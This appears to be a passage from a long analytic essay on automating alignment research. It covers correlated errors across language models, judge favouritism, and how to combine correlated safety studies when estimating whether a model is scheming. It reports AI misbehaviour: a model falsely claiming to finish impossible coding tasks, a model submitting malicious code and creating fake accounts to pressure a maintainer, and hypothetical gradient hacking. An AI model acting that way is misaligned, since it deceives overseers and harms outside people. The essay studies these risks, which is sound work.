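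The other two capability tests do not show the same pattern. MMLU scores were flat or higher in eight of the ten studies and GSM8K mathematics scores in seven, although GSM8K fell by 10.0 points in the reward hacking study. The damage seems to be mostly to instruction-following. A plausible reason is that a model has to learn to disregard some of its prompt to resist pressure or injected commands, and may then disregard legitimate instructions too. The agent behind the best deception method identified this risk in its paper and added training examples to prevent it, but the deception study was still among the five with the largest falls.

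The agents' search may also have pushed methods towards the rule's limit. A method can benefit from trading some instruction-following for a higher safety score, as long as it still passes. Something similar happened when teams of twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models. In those runs, the harness also rejected methods that made a model refuse harmless requests more often. With the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected methods broke this rule. The winning method for that model was exactly at the limit, and the winner for the 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

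In the averaging model, the capability rule creates a shared bias towards the conclusion "capability preserved". But the rule was part of the harness and the agents could not change it, so the experiment does not show that Claude would choose such a rule by default. A human team using the same harness would have passed the same methods, and the human proposals went through the same tests.

Chen and colleagues disclose the falls in an appendix and explain that the rule can exclude a collapse in capability but cannot show that capability is unchanged. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and describes capability as "largely" preserved. Anthropic's summary says the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", a stronger claim than the appendix supports.

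## Whether models from different developers make different mistakes

In Anthropic's August programme, Claude models both did the research and checked it. Giving one of these roles to another developer's model is an obvious safeguard, but it helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In 1986, computer scientists tested whether different human programmers make different mistakes, and a group has now repeated the test with coding agents.

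### Coding agents repeat a 1986 experiment

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, mostly because of a few recurring errors in geometry.

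In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode. They used 23 models and three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any part of its output differed from that of the researchers' own reference program. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed.

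If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led two or more to fail on the same input about 115 times. This happened 429 times. The comparison understates the overlap, because most of the expected 115 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times and was bound to fail alongside others by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, about 5 joint failures would be expected under independence, but there were 419. The Python programs and the Pascal programs also had 419 each. All of these are among the 429 inputs, so programs in different languages must have failed on almost the same ones.

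The main cause was computing the wrong circle. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The two circles can differ greatly in size when the points are nearly in line. For points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1 and the circumcircle has a radius of about 5. Several agent systems made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

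Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits two other conditions, which left open how to measure an angle. But the question about circles has one right answer, and the failures there more likely occurred because the circumcircle has a familiar formula.

They also compared the programs in pairs. A comparison is possible only if both programs failed at least once, which leaves 210 pairs:

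| | Same agent system | Different agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 52 | 158 |
| Failed on exactly the same inputs | 34 (65%) | 87 (55%) |
| Failures not positively correlated | 6 (12%) | 50 (32%) |

Changing the agent system therefore helped a little, but more than half of the mixed pairs still had identical failures. The figures are an imperfect guide to differences between developers, because the table contains no OpenAI programs (none of Codex's programs failed) and Google models ran in both the Gemini and OpenCode systems.

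Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. If failures had been independent, however, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, nearly the whole set of shared failures. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three had in common. In the averaging model, the first kind of mistake corresponds to an executor's own bias, b, and the second to the common bias, c.

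### The same wrong answers

Two studies from 2025 measured shared mistakes on a larger scale, using multiple-choice questions. In June, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

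These chance rates are easy to exceed because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would often choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Agreement above the chance rate therefore doesn't show that the models learned the mistake from a common source.

After adjustment for accuracy and other features, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different developers, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on wrong answers more often than two average models did, by about 14 points on Helm and 5 on the other leaderboard. A laboratory that pairs the best models from two developers might therefore get less variety than it would from two weaker ones.

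Four months earlier, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had found the same trend with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and would share a wrong answer on 1.3 percent, so the expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, they exceed the expected agreement by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability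 each model gives to every option, so it counts near agreement too.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, but three studies from 2026 made similar measurements on newer ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims. Its figures in the table come from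 *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer.

| Study | Task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

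In every row, models from different families made somewhat less similar errors than models from the same family, but the difference was never more than 0.10, and most of the correlation remained. In Kohli's study, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Kohli converts the average correlation r among k models into a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), the same formula that gives the effective number of studies in the averaging model. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 give 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the number to 1.9. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong 9 percent of the time. If the models had been independent, a unanimous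 answer would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

The items had no objectively correct answers, so Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. Simulated panels of these annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but the comparison with models favours the annotators because their majority defined the correct answers.

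Models also share errors when they estimate a quantity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions. A surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong at once, which raises the correlation for both people and models.

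A whole group of models can also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs imply. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, about 2.5 times as many as those correlations implied. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of the 17, which would also make every model appear to fail.

Knowing who developed two models gives only a rough idea of whether they will differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the structure of 38 models' writing by measuring how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses together. Pairs that wrote less alike tended to give fewer identical wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting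 for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

### Judges and their relatives

A judge model might also give a related model's work better marks than it deserves. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51 percent compared with 41.

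A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This can explain the result even if the judge doesn't favor related models. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for the others. The method overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and underrated models that were more accurate.

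Newer judges also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked the eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared that rank with the average rank from the other seven judges. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the models' names made the effect slightly smaller.

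The closest evidence on an executor and a reviewer that are different models from one family comes from older open models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own. A family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. This may be partly because text from their own family was more predictable to judges, and adjusting for predictability removed 61 percent of the estimated effect. The order of the answers was a larger problem, since swapping them changed the verdict in 55 percent of comparisons.

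Tests on alignment work have been more reassuring. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models for their behaviour under pressure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro judged the same transcripts and favoured the Claude models by 0.39 and 0.35 points, so the Claude models probably did behave better. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had agents explain a model's internal workings and found that judges did not consistently favour agents from their own model family.

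In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents, the researchers replaced a Claude judge and a Claude-simulated user with models from other developers. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first each time. GPT-5.4 did relatively better with its own model in those roles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with its own. Favouritism therefore seems to depend on the task and the judge, and it may be strongest where a judge ranks polished answers by overall quality.

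Strictness is a simpler difference between judges, and it could matter more to an alignment study. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following, had three judges grade the same responses from 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1 percent of them and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2 percent. Claude was the more lenient of the two with nearly all the models. The gap was 8.7 points on Claude Opus 4.6's own responses and 7.0 points on average, so little of it came from Claude favouring its own responses.

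A constant difference in strictness between judges largely cancels out when a study uses the same judge to compare a model before and after training, but not when the study has a fixed pass mark, such as counting a model as safe if the judge approves 65 percent of its responses. An executor that always chose the lenient judge would then give its studies a shared bias towards passing.

### Similar scores and different conclusions

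Other evidence suggests that models from different developers differ enough to change a study's result. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models that scored above 60 percent on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult questions. Each pair of these models disagreed on between 16 and 38 percent of the questions.

The top models disagreed on thousands of questions, but their errors could still be highly correlated. Two independent models that each answered 70 percent of ten-option questions correctly would disagree on about half of them, and the top models disagreed on a smaller share.

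Such differences matter when a model produces the data for a study. In a trial of a reading programme for young children, trained people had scored pupils' essays. Yang and Wang had eight open models score the same essays and left the rest of the analysis unchanged. The programme's effect was 0.44 standard deviations with human scores, but with the models' scores it ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B). The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores overall, at 0.73, still gave a fairly small effect.

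All eight estimates were also below the human one, so averaging them would not have reproduced the original result. Yang and Wang emphasise the spread, but the shared direction matters just as much for a field that relies on several AI systems. It might have a harmless explanation, because random scoring errors make an effect look smaller in standard deviations, and the human estimate is not necessarily the true one. Still, a reader who saw only the eight model-based estimates would have had no reason to suspect that human scores gave a larger effect.

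In a second reanalysis, the conclusion depended on the model. Human coders had found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Some models reproduced this finding, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B produced the opposite result. Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B labeled about half of the news items differently.

A simulation in the same paper shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The true effect of a drug was 1.0. One annotator was right 85 percent of the time and made its mistakes at random, which led to an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right about 94 percent of the time but made most of their mistakes in one arm of the trial, which led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

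If training makes a model's flattery subtler, the judge model in an alignment study may miss more of it after training than before, and the training will appear to have worked better than it did. A judge from another developer would reveal this only if it could recognise the subtler flattery.

### When the reviewer is related to the executor

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows how much a reviewer from another family might help. Suppose the executor accepts a false claim with probability p₁, the reviewer does so with probability p₂, and their errors have correlation r. The probability that both accept it is:

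p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the executor and the reviewer each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, the reviewer would miss 10 percent of the executor's errors. It would miss 42 percent with the same-family correlation of 0.36, and 33 percent with the correlation of 0.26 for different families.

The measured benefit was smaller and less reliable than this. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when they were from the same family and 8.9 percent when they were not. With another type, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9 percent, so the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. The models' accuracy evidently mattered more than whether they were related, so a laboratory that replaced an accurate reviewer with a weaker one from another developer could end up accepting more false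 claims.

These figures may be too optimistic for a model that reviews its own work, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's programme. Each same-family pair consisted of two different models, such as a large one and a small one, and two copies of one model could easily make more similar errors. The formula also applies only to two models that judge the same claims separately. A reviewer usually reads the executor's report first, and a persuasive report could make the reviewer's errors more similar to the executor's.

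Favouritism is a greater risk when the reviewer assesses the study itself than when it grades a third developer's model, because the executor wrote the study's plan, code and conclusions. If Ansari and colleagues' result carries over, a reviewer running on the same model as the executor would rate that writing too highly. It would also tend not to question the executor's defaults, so its approval would add little evidence that a different analytic choice would have given the same answer.

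### From quiz questions to analytic choices

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with right answers, so it applies best to the parts of an alignment study that also have right answers, where an executor can use the wrong formula, mislabel a column or misread a confidence interval. The circumcircle mistake suggests that agents from several developers may make the same error of this kind, and that a vote among them may not remove it.

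The evidence is less informative about whether a whole literature leans in one direction. Two models can give the same wrong answers without tending to err high or low. A second model would often fail to catch such errors, but they would not add up to a shared bias. Kohli's data contain one example of a consistent direction. When all nine models were wrong, about half of the confusions were answers of "contradiction" where the human majority had answered differently, although "contradiction" was the right answer to only 16.5 percent of the items.

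Kim and colleagues counted wrong answers, but a choice between several defensible options has no wrong answer to count. Training pushes every developer's model towards the right answer to a mathematics problem, but there is no such common target for whether to measure sycophancy with SycEval or ELEPHANT. Models could differ more on such choices, or they could converge because they have learned from the same papers. A study by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim and colleagues cite, gives some support to the second possibility. It found that on open-ended creative tasks, different models' responses resemble one another much more than different people's do.

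In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a program could check the conditions about angles by measuring the angle directly or by using its complement. The two methods gave different results in borderline cases because of how the specification defined equality. The failures that the researchers traced to this choice were in programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas the circumcircle mistake appeared across agent systems. This is only one specification, but it fits the idea that models from different developers can share a mistake and still resolve an ambiguity differently.

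In the studies of data analysis, agents from different developers sometimes made different choices and sometimes made the same one. Codex and Claude Opus usually chose different units for "trading volume", so using a second developer's agent would have exposed the ambiguity in the term at once. Both agents always controlled for national income in the immigration data, so a second developer's agent would not have revealed that doing so was a choice.

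## Adding up correlated studies in a safety assessment

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine many studies into one answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, UK AI Security Institute (AISI), May 2026) examines this step. It calls the result an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that a new AI agent is not scheming. *Scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It should be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred models assessed as having a 1 percent chance of scheming are in fact scheming.

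Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1. If the assessment is good enough, Agent N+1 joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2. They set aside the danger of sabotage by agents and worry that agents with no hidden goal could still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. Individual studies might contain errors that nobody notices. But the assessment can also fail when every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, if whoever combines them treats those uncertainties as independent.

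### Why AI-run studies might share more errors

Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlation to agents, reviewers and the research process. Agents share weights, training data and the biases of whatever graded them in training. Human reviewers share blind spots. Studies can also share methods and assumptions, whoever runs them. The paper's example is ten studies that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the persona selection model, a theory that an AI assistant's behaviour comes from a humanlike character selected by training. If the theory is wrong, all ten studies may no longer be good evidence.

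Shared methods and reviewers' blind spots affect human research too, so the case that automation makes the problem worse depends mainly on the errors agents make. Developers train agents to win human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, where the model under test can read it. If an agent did this by default, all of its studies would lean towards a favourable result, because a scheming model would know when to behave well.

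Overstating success would push results in the same direction. The paper cites a developer's report from April 2026 in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples. One agent's error can also spread to others. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes AI models that got something important wrong on very hard tasks, apparently because another AI's output had misled them. He bases this mostly on his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 rather than on a count of cases.

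Nobody has measured whether AI-run alignment studies have more correlated errors than human-run ones, and Bowkis and colleagues write only that they "may". The studies that measured correlations between models' errors mostly used questions with known answers, and few included people for comparison.

### Ten favourable studies

The paper gives no numbers for its ten-study example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that, before any study, there is a 20 percent chance that a model is scheming. Each study comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the model is not scheming and 0.45 if it is. A favourable result therefore halves the odds of scheming. The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and ten independent favourable studies reduce them to 0.25/1,024, a chance of about 0.02 percent.

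Now allow a 5 percent chance that an assumption shared by all ten studies is false. If it is false, the studies cannot detect scheming, and they come out favourable at the 0.9 rate either way. Ten favourable results are then less likely from a scheming model than from a safe one by a factor of:

0.95 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.05 = 0.051

Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 0.051 gives a chance of about 1.3 percent, some fifty times higher than before.

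| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming, studies independent | Chance of scheming, 5% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.26% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 1.23% |

Each new study halves the term containing (1/2)¹⁰, but the 0.05 stays the same. The evidence can therefore never reduce the odds by more than a factor of 20, however many studies of this kind the agents run. Four or five independent studies would reduce the odds by about as much.

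After ten studies, about 98 percent of the remaining risk of scheming comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. Ten more studies of the same kind would lower that risk only from 1.26 to 1.23 percent. One favourable study of equal quality that did not need the assumption would lower it to 0.63 percent. Evidence that reduced the chance of a false assumption from 5 to 1 percent would lower the risk of scheming to 0.27 percent. The ten favourable results slightly raise the chance that the assumption is false, to about 6 percent, because a false assumption makes favourable results more likely.

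A cautious reader might give less weight to every AI-run study, letting each favourable result reduce the odds of scheming by a fifth instead of a half. Ten studies would then leave a 2.6 percent chance of scheming, which is more cautious than the example requires. But fifty studies would leave only 0.0004 percent, when the right answer is still 1.2 percent. Discounting each study does not limit their combined effect, and the problem gets worse as the number of studies grows. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to produce much larger bodies of evidence than human research does.

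The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a false assumption might weaken the studies without making them useless. If a scheming model passed each study 80 percent of the time instead of 90, ten favourable studies would leave a 0.4 percent chance that the model is scheming, and further studies would keep lowering it.

### Human fields share assumptions too

The same arithmetic applies to human researchers, so automation would make the assessment worse in this respect only if agents were more likely than people to share a false assumption. The final risk rises almost in proportion to that likelihood. If automation raised it from 5 percent to 10 percent, ten favourable studies would leave a 2.5 percent chance of scheming instead of 1.3 percent.

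Human alignment research may not be very diverse to begin with. In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others announced Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate much of its alignment research. Its founders believe that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They were recruiting for an alternative, so they had a reason to stress this. But if they are right, an assessment written entirely by people would also have a low limit on how much evidence it could provide. The paper's comparison between human and AI research would then matter less than the assumptions both share.

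### Whether later experience would correct the mistake

Other sciences also make collective mistakes and usually recover. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues expect less of this correction in alignment. A developer who wants a more capable model can train one, test it and try again. But the real test of alignment is whether a model misbehaves when it has the power to do serious harm, and nobody can run that test safely. An over-optimistic assessment could therefore lead a developer to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. The argument draws on a note by Charlie Griffin, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), which suggests that alignment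 may lack tasks whose outcomes provide safe feedback.

Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much experimental alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating.

The shared errors in air-pollution research, brain imaging and the Qwen experiments partly support Carlsmith. Researchers found them through tests with a known right answer, using artificial death records, scans of resting people and worthless rewards, rather than through real-world consequences. Alignment researchers can build similar tests, for instance by training a model to have a hidden objective and checking whether their methods find it. But these cases don't show that such errors can be found quickly. The S-PLUS default lasted for years and the brain-imaging assumption for about two decades, while a developer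 may decide on its next release within months.

Alignment also gets some feedback from real failures. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 exceeded its limits during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, and AISI tightened its security and monitoring and investigated why the model had behaved this way. The incident was strong evidence against any earlier judgement that the model would respect its limits. The claim that alignment has no safe feedback is therefore too strong for current models.

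Irving worries that this feedback may stop being informative. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving pointed out that all present evidence comes from models that are below human level in many ways, and that their behaviour could shift suddenly once they pass it. In about 2022, for example, a DeepMind team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote racist poems. No number of tests on factual questions would have revealed this.

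The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models should generalise better. Irving thought this might be true but did not want to rely on it. Every study of today's models, whether run by a person or an AI, depends on the same assumption that its results will carry over to much stronger models.

### Whether benchmarks settle the matter

Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained models to score better on public safety benchmarks, responded to the paper. They accept that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through, but argue that their own programme relies on "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" to determine whether a method works.

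That answers one part of the problem well, because an agent cannot turn a failed method into a success by writing a persuasive report. But somebody still has to judge what a benchmark score implies about the model's behaviour after release, and Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the hardest judgements to supervise. In the ten-study example, benchmarks would make it more certain that all ten results were favourable, but they would not change the 5 percent.

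Chen and colleagues concede much of this. They call their benchmarks proxies and say the results may not extend to open-ended research. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

Several benchmarks may also amount to fewer separate tests than their number suggests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that infers hidden traits from answers to individual questions. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about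 ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on the whole benchmark.

A model that really is safer should do better on every good benchmark, so correlated scores do not necessarily mean correlated errors. For scheming, however, the overlap between these benchmarks is a problem, because a model that refuses strictly could pass several of them whether or not it had a hidden goal. A reader should therefore not count each pass as separate evidence.

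### Modelling the dependence

Safety engineers already have a tool for evidence that is not independent, the *Bayesian network*. It is a diagram of claims, with arrows showing which claims affect the probability of others. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby to use such networks in safety cases. The ten-study calculation is a small example, in which arrows lead to each result from two claims, that the model is scheming and that the shared assumption is true.

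The network gives the right answer only if somebody has thought of the assumption. Without those arrows, the same calculation would give 0.02 percent. Some links are easy to spot, such as two studies using the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to stay unknown. They also note that comparing studies in pairs can miss a dependence within a larger group. For instance, suppose study A is flawed if one coin lands heads, study B is flawed if another coin does, and study C is flawed if exactly one of them does. Knowing that one study is flawed doesn't change the probability that either of the others is, but the number of flawed studies is always zero or two.

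New links between studies can also appear as models change. If Agent N+1 learned *gradient hacking* (manipulating its own training to protect its goals), every study that assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

An assessor can allow for unknown links between the studies by guessing the probability that some assumption behind all of them is false. This limits how strong the combined evidence can be, even if nobody can name the assumption. The result depends heavily on the guess. After ten favourable studies, the chance of scheming is 0.3 percent if the guess is 1 percent, and 4.8 percent if it is 20 percent. Even so, other people can dispute a stated guess of, say, 5 percent, which is harder to do when an assessor treats the studies as independent and so sets the guess to zero without saying so.

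Another approach is to reduce the amount of evidence. An agent could select the most important studies, but then the assessor has to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could periodically run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. The better a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies, the higher those studies would score. People could check a handful of studies much more carefully than thousands. But if the original studies shared an error, their conclusions would contain it, and the scoring would reward new studies that reproduced it.

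Resolution, whose founders cite the paper, plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory so that each can screen out false progress that the other misses. It also expects to have models check their work against a model from another family. In the ten-study example, adding a study that did not need the shared assumption halved the risk, and a theoretical result could serve as that study. A proof has its own assumptions, but its author has to write them down, so a reviewer can see them. The founders acknowledge that their proofs will cover only simplified settings, and they are not confident that automated research will succeed in time.

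## How a research community could detect a shared bias

In the ten-study example, the assessor had to guess the probability that all ten studies shared a false assumption. A research community can replace part of that guess with measurement. The earlier cases suggest how, because they differ in what exposed the bias or could have exposed it:

| Bias | What exposed it, or would have |
|---|---|
| Early stopping in S-PLUS | Changing the setting, then artificial death records with a known effect |
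| False clusters in brain imaging | Scans of resting people, in which there was no effect to find |
| Gains from random rewards in Qwen | A worthless reward, then other model families |
| The unit for "trading volume" | Agents from a second developer |
| Lost instruction-following that passed the capability rule | Ten small falls, seen together |

Rerunning the same analysis with the same tool would have exposed almost none of these. The exception is trading volume, on which the Sonnet agents' runs split evenly.

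### Repeat runs of one model

The simplest test is to give one model the same brief many times. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran one task 480 times on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models had to clean twelve years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, calculate how often each department reappointed people, and test whether that rate depended on the number of appointments. Each combination of model, prompting style and temperature (which controls how random the output is) had ten runs.

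Identical runs could give different results even at a temperature of zero. The estimated slopes formed clusters and varied in sign, although most were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The differences mostly began in data preparation, such as how the code broke ties when sorting or whether it kept records with no organisation name.

Repeat runs measure this scatter, but a choice the model makes every time doesn't add to it. When the prompts came one step at a time, every run of Gemini Flash 3 failed at the second step because of the same file path mistake. That failure was obvious, but an equally consistent choice about missing records would have looked like a reliable result.

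The study contains a hint of such a bias. Where the models' reappointment rates differed from a human analyst's, nearly all were lower. Without the human figures, no number of repeated runs would have shown this. Cui and Alexander caution that a different answer is not necessarily wrong, and they recommend using models from at least two providers.

Repeating a data analysis is cheap. Miao and colleagues' agents cost about $1.68 each to run on the immigration data, and Gao and Xiao's cost about $10 each, including two rounds of revision. An alignment study that trains models can cost far more.

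### The same studies with several families

In a crossed rerun, several model families each carry out the same set of studies. Suppose three families run four studies of different training methods, twice each. The entries in this invented example are the average fall in sycophancy, in percentage points:

| Study | Family X | Family Y | Family Z | Study average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
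| 2 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Family average | 11 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

Each result then splits into parts:

result = overall average + study effect + family effect + interaction + scatter

Study 1 is 5 points below the overall average of 9, and Family X is 2 points above it, so X should find a fall of 6 points in study 1. It finds 7. The extra point is the interaction, the part of X's deviation that is specific to this study. If X's two runs gave 5.5 and 8.5, their distances from 7 are scatter. With the same gap of 3 points between the two runs in every cell, the variance divides as follows:

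| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 16.5 | 75% |
| Family | 2.7 | 12% |
| Interaction | 0.5 | 2% |
| Scatter | 2.25 | 10% |

The family share looks minor only because the effects of the four training methods differ so much. Over hundreds of studies, the scatter and the interaction would average out, while X's results would stay 4 points above Z's. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes noise from repeated runs and prompt wordings, which shrinks within one design, from the model's contribution, which shrinks only when a researcher averages over designs with different models. A crossed rerun should therefore report the family effect in the units of the result. Here the gap between X and Z is nearly four times its standard error of 1.06, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

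Researchers also need to vary the harness separately from the model. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test of agents on scientific problems, moving one model to a different harness raised its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model within a harness made a difference of 5.1 to 6.0 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026) found that the model mattered more than the harness on medical tasks, accounting for 57.5 percent of the variance on average, while run-to-run differences accounted for 18.2 percent. Both papers measured how well agents performed, not whether their conclusions leaned one way. Still, if a rerun compares Claude in one harness with GPT in another, researchers cannot tell whether the model or the harness caused a difference in the results.

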